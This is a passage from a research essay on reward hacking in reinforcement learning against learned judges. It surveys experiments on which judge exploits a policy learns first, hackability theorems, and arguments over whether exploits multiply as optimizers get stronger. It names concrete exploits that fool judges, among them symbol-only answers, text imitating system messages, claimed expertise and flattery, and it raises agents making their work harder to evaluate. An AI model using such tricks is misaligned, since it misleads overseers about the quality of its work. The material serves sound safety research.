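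Greater capability may also make policies less likely to use some exploits. In the 2024 experiments without a separate reward model, smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. If larger policies rely less on length, they could abandon some crude exploits while acquiring more elaborate ones, so the total could rise or fall. Wang and colleagues expect a phase transition after which models learn more than isolated tricks. Of the four kinds of strength, capability seems the most likely to produce exploits that nobody could have predicted from weaker policies. However, none of these experiments measured how the number of exploit classes changes with policy size.

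### Range of actions

A policy's *range of actions* can affect which exploits it can reach, even if neither its skill nor the pressure on it changes. Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to a particular set of policies, so enlarging that set can make an unhackable proxy hackable.

In the paper's cleaning robot example, the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. If the robot's battery lasts for at most one room, this proxy is safe, because every room is worth the same to the owner. With a larger battery, the proxy becomes hackable, because the robot could instead clean the bedroom and the kitchen, which is better for the owner but gets no reward under the proxy.

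If a proxy ranks two policies in the wrong order, adding a third policy doesn't correct that mistake. So a wider range of actions should leave the number of possible exploit classes the same or increase it.

How often research agents use exploits depends heavily on the kind of task. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that 17 models hacked in 30.5% of their attempts at research-pipeline tasks but only 2.9% of their attempts at more specialized ones, and that task structure explained much more of the variation than the choice of model.

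### Knowledge of the judge

A policy can also become stronger by learning what the judge accepts. It can then work out which wrong answers are likely to pass, rather than having to find an exploit by chance.

Some of this knowledge can come from training itself. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) describes a learned capability that includes assessing whether an answer is correct and predicting whether the proxy will accept it. The paper studies this capability as something a model can learn in training before any reward hacking is visible. Researchers can also teach a model about judges' biases directly.

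Even a hint that a flaw exists can affect whether a model exploits it, as it did for the Qwen models in EleutherAI's coding experiments. An instruction to look for exploits makes a model more likely to use exploits it could already write, but doesn't make it better at programming.

Knowing more about the judge can therefore increase the number of exploits a policy finds without increasing the number that exist. It also makes forecasting harder, because an exploit that never appears in a large sample from a poorly informed policy may become common once the policy can reason about the judge.

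### Predicting the first exploit from exposure

How often a policy produces an exploit and how often the judge falls for it can be combined in one number. Lyu and colleagues call it *exposure*:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate.

Exposure is the expected number of times per training step that the judge rewards the exploit at the start of training. In the experiments, each GRPO step used 32 prompts with 8 responses each, or 256 responses. One judge accepted a response made only of symbols on 63% of problems. If a policy writes such a response 0.3% of the time, the exposure is 256 × 0.003 × 0.63, or about 0.5 rewards per step. If it does so 4% of the time, the exposure is about 6.5.

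To test whether exposure matters, the researchers had to vary what a policy tends to write separately from the judge's weaknesses. Their policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, almost never produced any of the 14 patterns on their list on its own, so even a judge that accepted all 14 would have rewarded only about 0.03 such responses per step.

They therefore *seeded* the patterns by taking 2,000 of the policy's own correct answers, replacing some with examples of the 14 patterns, and fine-tuning the policy on the result. They divided the patterns at random into three groups. In one starting policy, each pattern in the first group made up 0.3% of the fine-tuning data, each in the second 1.2%, and each in the third 4%. They rotated these doses among the groups to make two more starting policies, so every pattern appeared once at each dose. The judges and their false-positive rates stayed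 the same.

Before training, they sampled 4,000 responses from each starting policy on problems of each difficulty to measure propensity. They also gave each judge one fixed example of every pattern on 471 problems to measure its false-positive rate. Then they carried out 36 main runs of 300 steps each, with seven judges in all:

- 24 runs paired four judges with hard and easy problems and with the three starting policies
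- 9 runs tested three further judges on hard problems
- 3 runs used a policy without any seeded patterns, as a control

A pattern counted as exploited when wrong responses that fit it but were still accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks.

This happened in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only 6, and the one with the highest propensity in only 2. In 5 runs, the first pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity, but came first because the product of the two was largest.

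Exposure had a smaller advantage in predicting which patterns a policy would exploit at all. In the first 24 runs, it separated exploited from unexploited patterns with an AUC of 0.974, against 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone. Someone who has tested only the judge can therefore predict fairly well which patterns a policy will exploit, but can't reliably tell which it will exploit first.

The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict whether policies would exploit it (AUC 0.379). One judge, fine-tuned from another for verification, was more accurate than the original on ordinary responses (97.9% against 93.3%). Yet on hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

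No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 met the criterion for exploitation in the main runs. In the example above, the pattern with an exposure of 0.5 is well below that level, and the one with an exposure of 6.5 is well above it.

But the level depends partly on how long the runs are. Lyu and colleagues found that exploitation began at a step roughly inversely proportional to exposure. Their fitted line puts that step at about 40 for an exposure of 6.5 and about 600 for an exposure of 0.5, which is twice the length of the longest run. Exploitation of the weaker pattern might have begun in a longer run, which would be an effect of pressure in the ordinary sense. The pattern could also have disappeared first, since seeded patterns tended to fade unless the judge rewarded them.

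Seeded examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than normal, so the researchers did six more runs with only two seeded patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose pairs in which exposure favored one pattern and either propensity or the false-positive rate favored the other. In every run, the model exploited the pattern with higher exposure first. Exploitation began earlier than predicted, at 62% to 73% of the expected step, so exposure predicted the order better than the timing.

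### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

In the main runs, exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 didn't spread. Among 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their problem set, 7 had exploitation only on the hard set, and none had it only on the easy set.

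The way GRPO compares responses explains much of this. If a judge accepts a share q of the eight responses in a group, each accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems, which gave each accepted response an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted 61% to 67% of responses to easy problems, where the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8. The same successful exploit changes the policy less when most of the other responses also earn the reward.

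On average, training also reinforces an exploit only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses in the group. A pattern with a false-positive rate of 63% has a large advantage on hard problems, where the judge accepts about 21% of responses, but does slightly worse than an ordinary attempt on easy problems, where the judge accepts 64%. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for this comparison, the AUC rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

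A more capable policy should find fewer problems hard, so a given exploit would pay off on fewer of them. Developers who respond by choosing harder problems would restore the incentive. This means that a comparison between a weak and a strong policy on the same problems changes both the policy and the difficulty it faces. (The hard and easy sets in these experiments also came from partly different sources, and no run used sets from a single source, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap.)

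Difficulty seems to matter outside GRPO as well. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with ways to cheat available in each game. In most combinations of model and game, the models cheated more often as the games got harder, although each combination was played only ten times per level. This suggests that difficulty can make a model more likely to use an exploit, as well as increase the reward for using it.

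### One run shows only one or two exploits

Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs. Ten of these runs had one exploited pattern each and two had two, for a total of 14 cases. Nine of the cases occurred in the first 24 runs and involved only four different patterns. A developer who watched any one run would have seen at most two exploited patterns, however many weaknesses the judge had.

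The process is close to winner-take-all, because as one exploit spreads, it fills the groups of responses and leaves fewer samples in which others could appear. *Echo Chamber* (2025) describes a similar pattern in ordinary training on mathematics, where reinforcement learning consistently converged on one dominant type of output. In one of Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, 94% of the outputs at the policy's highest gold rating began with the same line.

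An exploit that the judge accepts more often can replace the one that spread first. In one of the two-pattern experiments, the judge accepted responses made only of symbols 69% of the time and a bare opening phrase 86% of the time. The policy wrote the symbols about four times as often as the phrase, so in both runs the symbols spread first, at step 40. Once they filled most of each group, the average response had about a 69% chance of acceptance, so the opening phrase, at 86%, was above average. The phrase met the criterion for exploitation 10 steps later in one run and 130 in the other, and replaced the symbols in both.

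Three of the six two-pattern runs had such a takeover by step 300. The patterns that took over started with exposures between 0.89 and 1.46, below the level that seemed necessary in the main runs. In every run with a second exploit, the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. But for a pattern to take over, the policy also has to keep producing it. In another of the two-pattern runs, the pattern with the higher false-positive rate disappeared from the policy's responses, and the first exploit remained.

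Blocking an exploit can also reveal others. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the main runs with one pattern automatically rejected, as if a developer had fixed that weakness. In two runs, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, which hadn't been the first one exploited, and the pattern that had originally spread did so again. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that had originally spread, and a different one spread instead, delayed by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

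Exposure correctly predicted the winner in three of these four runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted none of the winners. In the fourth run, text imitating a system message ranked first by exposure. The judge accepted it 30% of the time but also accepted 26% of the starting policy's responses, so the pattern had almost no advantage over them. The winner, which ranked third by exposure, was a claim of correctness that appealed to the writer's expertise.

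### Different habits lead to different exploits

Two policies trained against the same judge can exploit different weaknesses, because the weaknesses a policy finds depend on what it already tends to write. One judge in the two-pattern experiments accepted unsupported explanations 90% of the time and claims of expertise 61% of the time. Against that judge, policies seeded with both patterns, but with more of the claims, exploited the claims first. Policies seeded with explanations and imitation system messages exploited the explanations first.

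An exploit can spread more easily if it starts from a habit that accompanies good work. In the experiments with added bonuses, the researchers used an odds ratio to compare how often a feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. On an instruction-following dataset, exploitation began at step 116 for the favored words (ratio 1.09), step 301 for the format (0.86), and step 478 for self-praise (0.53). Training may have reinforced the favored words at first only because they often appeared in good responses.

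In two of the eight combinations of dataset and bonus, the policy never exploited the bonus. The researchers suspect that the relevant behaviour was too rare in those cases for the policy to discover it in the available training time.

*Echo Chamber* found that models of different sizes converged on different types of output even when they had trained on the same data, which complicates any comparison between weaker and stronger optimizers. If a larger model uses an exploit that a smaller one didn't, the reason may be that it has different habits, and a small model with those habits might have found the same exploit. To attribute the exploit to greater capability, researchers would need to seed the smaller model with the behaviour, or at least try several small models with different training.

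The same point weakens evidence that a judge has only a few exploits. If ten runs with one policy all end in the same exploit, the judge may have only one serious weakness, or the policy may have a strong tendency toward that exploit. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by blocking the first exploit and by starting from policies with different tendencies.

### How far the exposure results extend

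Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy on mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and their main seeded runs started from only three versions of it. In the three control runs without seeding, the policy used no exploits within 300 steps. The results are therefore good evidence about which of several available exploits spreads first, but much weaker evidence about how exploits arise without seeding.

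These results also provide little evidence about unknown exploits. The monitoring program recognized only the 14 patterns, so it would not have counted a new kind of exploit if the policy had found one. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that larger policies may find new kinds. Researchers also cannot calculate an exploit's exposure until someone thinks to test it on the judge.

Very rare exploits cause a milder version of this problem, because ordinary sampling may give them a propensity of zero. In *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI researchers tried to estimate such small propensities by importance sampling. They generated the rare behaviour in another way, then corrected for how unlikely the policy was to produce it. Early in training, the estimates were too low by orders of magnitude. Yet their trend perfectly separated the exploit types that later emerged from those that didn't. The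 researchers caution that this prediction task may not resemble real ones, and that they haven't yet tested the method in actual reinforcement learning runs.

Newer judges were harder to fool with the known patterns. In the audit, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially one of them. Qwen3.8-27B accepted a bare opening phrase on 1.5% of problems, a single verdict word on 0.4%, and none of the other patterns. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a policy against Qwen3.8-27B because neither of those two patterns would have reached an exposure of even 0.17 with the seeded policies.

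That is some evidence that developers can eliminate a list of known exploits. The judge doesn't have to be large, since no policy exploited xVerify-0.5B-I during training, and it has only half a billion parameters. But other researchers had published all 14 patterns before the audit, and the audit used only one example of each. A judge could do well on the audit because it checks answers more carefully in general, or because its training included texts like the audit's examples. We would have reason to expect it to resist exploits that aren't on the list only in the first case.

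## The arguments for a growing list and for a short one

Exposure can rank only exploits that someone has already thought of testing. Whether stronger optimizers will find others is a question that people have mostly argued from the general nature of judges and optimizers. The argument for a growing list has four premises:

- A judge makes errors in many places that nobody has listed.
- A stronger optimizer reaches more of those places.
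- Some of the exploits it finds there differ in kind from earlier ones.
- When developers repair one exploit, the optimizer moves to the next best.

The argument for a short list also has four:

- Judges share training data and pretraining (the general training on text that comes before any training to judge), so they have the same few faults.
- A policy has few ways of influencing a judge that only reads text.
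- Optimizers settle on the cheapest exploit.
- Stronger policies can earn the reward honestly.

### Errors that nobody has listed

The idea behind the growth argument is older than language model judges. Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes it in *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry whose lead author was Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the entry, a designer gives an AI a goal because the best way to achieve it seems to be something good, but has overlooked "another option X′ you didn't imagine", which scores higher and isn't good.

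Call the goal U and the designer's real standard V. Among the options the designer considers, π₁ has the highest expected U and also does well on V. But the AI searches a larger set of options, and that set contains some π₀ with

E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁]

and a much lower V. In the case of a learned judge, U is the proxy reward and V is the true reward.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2009 that an AI's goal should be to keep improving how well it compresses its sensory data. He expected such an AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky answered that it would score higher by building a device that encrypts a very regular stream of data and later reveals the key. The data would look random at first, then compress almost perfectly.

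Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to a learned judge in *Magical Categories*. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned to reward more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that the intelligent machines would fill the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. Hibbard replied that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build the recognition it needed.

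Hibbard's reply is still the main objection to this premise, because judges improve. The newest judges that Lyu and colleagues audited accepted almost none of the 14 known patterns. Wang and colleagues describe methods that update the judge as the policy changes, so that the policy can't keep exploiting the same blind spots.

A judge can be accurate on ordinary responses and still be wrong about the response with the highest score, which is the one an optimizer looks for. A face detector might classify every photograph in a test set correctly but still give its highest score to a pattern that nobody would call a face. Arbital similarly argues that the complexity of an AI's learned goals is no reason to worry less about what would maximize them, especially after the AI becomes more capable.

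People may also be bad at listing a judge's errors. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests that people asked how to achieve a goal automatically think of ways they would like. If so, handwritten lists will contain too many plausible exploits and too few strange ones. An automated search isn't biased in this way, so it is a fairer test of how many errors remain.

### What the theorems on hackability prove

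Skalse and colleagues showed mathematically that some error of this kind is nearly always present. Write J₁(π) for the expected true reward of a policy π, and J₂(π) for its expected proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are *equivalent* if they rank all the policies in the set in the same order. A reward function is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value.

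One theorem applies to sets of policies that contain an open set, which roughly means that the set includes some policy and every policy with sufficiently similar action probabilities. On such a set, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent, so a proxy that departs from the true ranking in any way is either trivial or hackable.

The cleaning robot, whose owner values all three rooms equally, illustrates this. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe if the robot can only clean a room or leave it, but not if it can clean a room with any probability. A policy of always cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A policy of cleaning the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, although the second has the higher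 true reward.

The same trick works more generally. Suppose a proxy gives two policies the same score although one is truly better. A tiny change to the better policy can lower its proxy score while leaving it better than the other, so the proxy ranks the pair wrongly. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that come close to the maximum reward, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, because Skalse and colleagues showed that both sets contain open sets.

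A second, more encouraging theorem shows that for a suitable finite set of policies and any true reward, there is always a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward towards a reward function that reverses some comparison between policies. The two policies must tie before their order reverses. A proxy taken from that point no longer distinguishes them, but it doesn't reverse any comparison.

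Skalse and colleagues originally required only that the set contain two policies with different *visit counts*. A policy's visit count F(s, a) is the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. Its expected reward is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition to require that the visit counts not all lie on one line. If they do, every reward function ranks the policies in order along the line, in the opposite order, or all equal. A non-trivial proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward must then reverse its ranking completely.

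The theorem about open sets is the closer match for language models, because training can change the probabilities of their responses by tiny amounts. Both proofs assume a finite number of states and actions. The open-set theorem supports the premise that judges make errors, but not the claim that these errors are of many kinds.

A single misranked pair is enough to make a proxy hackable. On an open set, one such pair implies infinitely many others, because small changes to either policy leave the order wrong. The robot could clean the attic 91% of the time, or 92%, and the proxy would still rank that robot below the one that cleans only the attic. But all these errors come from one fault: the proxy ignores the kitchen. The theorem would also hold for a proxy with a thousand unrelated faults, because it doesn't sort misranked pairs into kinds.

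A misranked pair of policies also isn't necessarily dangerous, because the better policy may be too complex for the optimizer to find. Skalse and colleagues point out that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

### Reaching more errors, and errors of a different kind

The claim that stronger optimizers reach more errors follows fairly directly from the reasoning about unforeseen maxima. During development, an AI may be able to consider only a limited set of harmless options. After it becomes more capable, it can consider a larger set that includes the harmful option π₀. The designer's tests were accurate, but they covered only the smaller set.

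A larger set of options may also contain better honest work, and a policy that learns to write correct proofs may have no use for fake ones. This holds only where the judge scores the honest work higher, because an optimizer selects by score alone. Even if a strong policy gives up a crude exploit that a weaker one used, the count of known classes doesn't fall, because it is cumulative.

It is much harder to show that some of the new exploits differ *in kind*, though past surprises offer some support. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment with a simulated running robot, in which better optimization produced a cartwheeling motion that beat previous scores by so much that it broke the simulator. But a program computed that robot's reward, so the experiment is weak evidence about learned judges.

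Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, offer a formal argument. They treat the quality of a piece of work as a list of N separate dimensions, of which the evaluation covers only K. An agent with limited effort then puts too little into the other dimensions, because it gets no reward for them. If the agent has T tools, each tool adds at least one dimension (whether the agent used it correctly), and so do some pairs of tools (whether the agent used the output of one properly as input to the other):

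N ≥ T + αT(T − 1)/2,

where α is the share of pairs that interact. With α = 0.2, ten tools give at least 19 dimensions and a hundred tools give at least 1,090. If developers can afford to check one dimension per tool, their coverage falls from at most 53% to at most 9%. Wang and Huang prove that coverage tends to zero as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

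They consider the objection that one judge could assess all of an agent's work at once, and reply that such a judge still returns a single number, so it covers only one dimension. This reply isn't convincing, because the true objective in their own model is also a single number, a weighted sum of all the dimensions. A judge that returned exactly that number would leave nothing to exploit. Some distortion probably remains because real judges don't weight every dimension perfectly, not because they return a single number.

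A more serious difficulty in measuring the list's length is that N, as Wang and Huang acknowledge, depends on how the analyst divides up quality. A thousand unchecked pairs of tools could count as a thousand kinds of exploit or as one, in which the agent passes on a result without checking it. The growth Wang and Huang describe also comes from a wider range of actions, not from greater skill with the same actions.

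Wang and Huang also describe what would be a new kind of exploitation by almost any count. They conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent gains more by making its work harder to evaluate than by improving it, because improvement brings diminishing returns. Such an agent would create new errors in the judge's verdicts as well as exploit existing ones. They offer only a partial analysis and say that testing the conjecture would require sufficiently capable systems.

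### What happens after a repair

The premise about repairs comes from Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*. If designers penalize the AI's preferred option X, "the next-best thing to do may be a very similar thing" that escapes the penalty. In the entry's main example, an AI whose goal is to make people happy plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalize that, it turns to cocaine, and when they penalize all known drugs, it considers inventing a new one. After further penalties, it plans to have an external machine administer the heroin, then to pay people to do it, and then to run an advertising campaign.

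The entry names three conditions under which this is likely:

- The AI searches for whatever best meets its criterion, so that blocking one option leads it to others that meet the same criterion.
- The space of options is too rich for the designers to be sure they have described everything near the blocked option.
- The designers can't specify exactly what they value.

The second condition fails in tic-tac-toe, because one can check every square and see that no other square behaves almost like the center. Chess is far too complicated to check this way, but a program can recognize checkmate exactly, so its designers don't have to keep adding rules about what counts as good play. A judge of whole-number math answers can likewise determine whether an answer is correct by comparing two numbers, but a judge of essays or medical advice has no such exact test.

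The word "similar" creates a problem for the growth argument. If each new exploit closely resembles the last, repairs lead to many variations rather than new kinds. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports something like this. Its experiments ran for up to 100 rounds in five simulated settings, with patches added between rounds. In most settings the best scores came early, but the number of loopholes kept rising to the end. Many patches addressed only the visible form of the exploit, and later outputs often used the same mechanism while appearing to comply with the patch's wording. The experiments therefore show a growing list if one counts loopholes, but a nearly constant one if one counts mechanisms.

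In the heroin example, the AI's exploits eventually change a great deal, from an injection to an advertising campaign. But the AI also becomes more intelligent between repairs, and each gain gives it new options. The argument that repairs lead to new kinds of exploit therefore also depends on the other premises about stronger optimizers.

A developer could also avoid the series by making a broader repair. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), one AI repeatedly looks for exploits in a benchmark and another repairs them. The paper claims that defences built against a weaker attacker should resist a stronger one if the weaker attacker could read the checker's code and the stronger one can't. If this holds widely, developers can defend against stronger optimizers in advance by giving their own testers more information. The claim is less reassuring when a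 strong policy has also learned how the judge works.

*Nearest unblocked strategy* replies that broad repairs are difficult because human values are complicated. "Poisonous" is one word, but an exact description of all poisonous molecules would be extremely long. An AI shown a few examples of bad behaviour is unlikely to learn exactly what counts as bad.

In a comment on the entry, a reader objected that people are unlikely to build a system that maximizes a goal and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties, because such a design "looks totally doomed". The reply was that the real disagreement might be over whether advanced AI systems will maximize anything over a rich space of options. For learned judges, the reader's objection now looks too optimistic. Developers do train policies to maximize a judge's score and subtract penalties for known faults, such as a per-token penalty on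 long answers.

### Do shared faults mean few faults?

The argument for a short list rests on judges learning from similar material. If annotators tend to prefer confident answers, reward models trained on their choices will tend to score those answers higher. Researchers have also found biases that many judges share.

Yet judges with a common origin can differ considerably. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, a judge fine-tuned for verification accepted a response made only of symbols on 63% of problems and a bare opening phrase on 61%, while the model it was fine-tuned from accepted them on 13% and 37%. This difference is compatible with a short list, since the two judges share the same weaknesses at different strengths. But other judges in the audit accepted almost nothing, so a list of weaknesses copied to them from one of these two would have been mostly wrong.

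A more basic objection is that similarity between judges doesn't limit how many faults each one has. Ten identical judges would share every fault, but they could have three faults or three thousand.

The argument from shared faults to few faults also assumes that a judge's systematic errors come from a small number of regularities in its training data, such as good answers being longer. Errors with no regular cause would be scattered, and a policy would have trouble learning to exploit them because success with one response would be little guide to the next. The assumption of few regularities is plausible for biases that come from annotators, but less plausible for text unlike anything in the training data, where no annotator's preference determined the score.

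### How many ways there are to influence a reader

Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into two broad categories. In one, the reward is flawed, and the agent earns it in a way the rules allow but the designers didn't intend. In the other, the agent exploits a bug or a missing constraint in its environment. They add that the boundary is fuzzy, because the reward and the environment together define the task.

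A policy that only submits text to a judge has little environment to exploit. It can get undeserved credit by being wrong in a way the judge doesn't notice, by presenting its work as better than it is, or by addressing the judge directly. It is hard to think of a fourth way, which is the main appeal of the premise that the list stays short.

But the list may be short only because its headings are broad. "Wrong in a way the judge doesn't notice" covers both an invented court ruling and a failure to mention a drug interaction. A developer would need to fix these separately, one with a database of cases and the other with medical knowledge.

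One answer is that such failures come from ignorance rather than bias, and that a single improvement can remove many of them. A judge that can look up sources may catch invented rulings, statistics and quotations. However, a judge that searches the web or runs code no longer relies only on the text of the response. The policy may then be able to influence the judge through what it finds or runs, so this repair can weaken the premise it was meant to support.

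### Why the cheapest exploit may hide the others

Exploits compete during reinforcement learning, and the first pattern to collect a few hundred rewards tends to take over. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, the patterns that spread had each earned between 234 and 804 rewards before they met the criterion for exploitation. Once a pattern has taken over, training does little to push the policy towards anything more elaborate. This would explain why people who train models so often see the same crude behaviour.

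The same experiments show why that observation can mislead. On hard problems, ten patterns had enough exposure that they were expected to spread, but they never did. In nine of those cases, a pattern with higher exposure spread in the same run instead.

Supporters of the short list can reply that an exploit is only worth using if it earns reward more easily than honest work and other exploits do. As developers repair the easiest exploits, the remaining ones should be rarer or less reliable, until solving the problem becomes the easier way to earn the reward. On this view, a judge may have thousands of theoretical weaknesses but only a handful worth exploiting.

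But how easy an exploit is depends on the policy. A weak policy would almost never produce a long proof with one well-hidden false step, even if the judge would readily accept it. A stronger policy might write such a proof as easily as a weak one pads an answer. The exploits that are easier than honest work could therefore change as policies improve, and the reply works only if honest work gets easier at a faster rate than elaborate exploits do.

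### When a policy can earn the reward honestly

In experiments by Lyu and colleagues, the policy exploited the judge only on problems it usually failed. A pass-or-fail judge gives a correct answer the full reward, so a policy that can solve the problem cannot raise its score by exploiting the judge.

Harder problems bring the incentive back, though, and many judges give scores with no practical ceiling. If a reward model gives an excellent essay 8 points and the same essay with some flattery 9, a model that can already write excellent essays still gains a point by flattering.

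More extensively trained models also do not always exploit less. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark of agents with tools in which DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, which is DeepSeek-V3 with additional reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. The survey treats this comparison as suggestive evidence about one model family, because the two models differ in both training and capabilities.

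Even if stronger policies exploit judges less often, they may not use fewer kinds of exploit. A policy that cheats on one task in a thousand could still cheat in a new way each time. Honest work shortens the list of exploits only if it removes the incentive to cheat so completely that the policy never explores the remaining ones.

### What would count against each premise

Most of these premises are compatible. A judge can have many unlisted errors while each policy settles on the cheapest, in which case a developer who never repairs the judge sees a short list and one who keeps repairing it sees a longer one. The sharpest conflict is over whether a strong optimizer finds exploits that differ in kind, even against a judge that only reads text. Each premise also makes a prediction that could turn out to be false:

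| Premise | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| *For a growing list* | |
| Judges have many unlisted errors | Several teams search the same judge independently, by hand and with optimizers, and keep finding the same few exploits |
| Stronger optimizers reach more of them | With the same tasks, judge and actions, a stronger policy finds nothing that weaker policies don't also find after more sampling |
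| Some new exploits differ in kind | People who have seen only the weaker policies' exploits correctly forecast all of the stronger policy's |
| Repair moves the optimizer to the next best exploit | After one or two repairs, further training raises the true reward along with the proxy, and no other exploit spreads |
| *For a short list* | |
| Judges have the same few faults | Judges with the same base model and training data turn out to have different kinds of weakness, not just different rates |
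| A policy has few ways to influence a judge that only reads text | A policy that only submits text finds an exploit that nobody forecast and that survives every existing repair |
| Optimizers settle on the cheapest exploit | Policies pass over an easy, reliable exploit in favor of an elaborate one, or keep using several unrelated exploits in one run |
| Stronger policies can earn the reward honestly | More capable policies exploit the judge more often on tasks that they can solve |

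## Evidence that exploits fall into a few families

If exploits fall into a few families, the same faults should appear in different judges, on different tasks and at every stage of training. Mahmoud and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They collected the mistakes that policies benefited from in rubric-based training and sorted them by kind.

### Sorting the mistakes of rubric verifiers

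The policy in their four main runs was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. Two runs used medical questions and two used science questions. In each domain, one run had a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

A panel of three judges from different developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference. On responses from the untrained policy, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on about 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. The panel also graded the policy's responses during the runs, but its verdicts did not affect the reward.

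Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked for criteria that the verifier now marked as met but had marked as unmet at the previous check. They called such a credit incorrect if all three panel judges rejected it. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of new credits that are incorrect:

exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

The sums run over all criteria for all test prompts. w is the criterion's weight, N is 1 if the verifier has newly credited it and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise. Suppose the verifier newly credits three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%.

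With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The trends are more informative than the levels. A criterion whose verdict has just changed is often a close call, so judges would disagree about many such criteria even if the policy exploited nothing. Some of the strong verifier's "incorrect" credits may also be the panel's mistakes, because the strong verifier matched human experts' grades about as well as the panel's members did on a separate set of responses.

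The decline under the weak verifier seems real, because it also appeared on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. In the weak-verifier run, the policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. In the strong-verifier run, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The four runs produced 53,447 incorrect credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining why the verifier had gone wrong, and the researchers clustered these sentences into three modes:

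- *Partial compound* (36.0%): the criterion has several parts, and the verifier gives credit for only some of them. For example, it asks for a drug and a dose, and the response names only the drug.
- *Implicit as explicit* (34.6%): the verifier credits something the response never states. A response might list a drug's dangers in pregnancy and get credit for advising pregnant patients to avoid it.
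- *Imprecise verification* (29.4%): the response is on the right topic but doesn't make the required claim. One criterion required the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A lenient verifier might accept a general remark about changes in the blood.

These shares barely changed during training, and they were nearly the same in both domains and for both verifiers. This is the best evidence so far that the list of exploits is short. The three modes could even count as one class under the same-repair rule, since replacing the weak verifier with the strong one reduced all three by nearly the same proportion.

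The policy may have gained credit in these runs just by writing longer responses, without needing to discover an exploit. Its medical responses became about four times as long under the weak verifier and nearly three times as long under the strong one. A longer response touches on more criteria, and a lenient verifier gives credit for many that the response only half satisfies.

### What the sorting could have missed

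The three modes are stable partly because of how the researchers obtained them. They instructed GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical structure of each failure, not its topic or content. That instruction removes most of the differences one would expect between medicine and science.

GPT-5.4 also saw only the criterion and the judges' explanations, not the response. If a response had won credit by flattering the verifier or citing an invented guideline, the description would have included this only if one of the judges had mentioned it. The modes therefore describe how the verifier misapplied a criterion, and there are few ways to do that. A verifier that wrongly marks a required statement as present has nearly always accepted part of it, something that implies it, or something close to it, so very different exploits could all be classified under these three modes.

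A smaller model, GPT-5.4-nano, then assigned each sentence to a mode or to "other", where a new kind of exploit would most likely end up. The three published shares add up to 100%, so either nothing went into "other" or the percentages exclude it.

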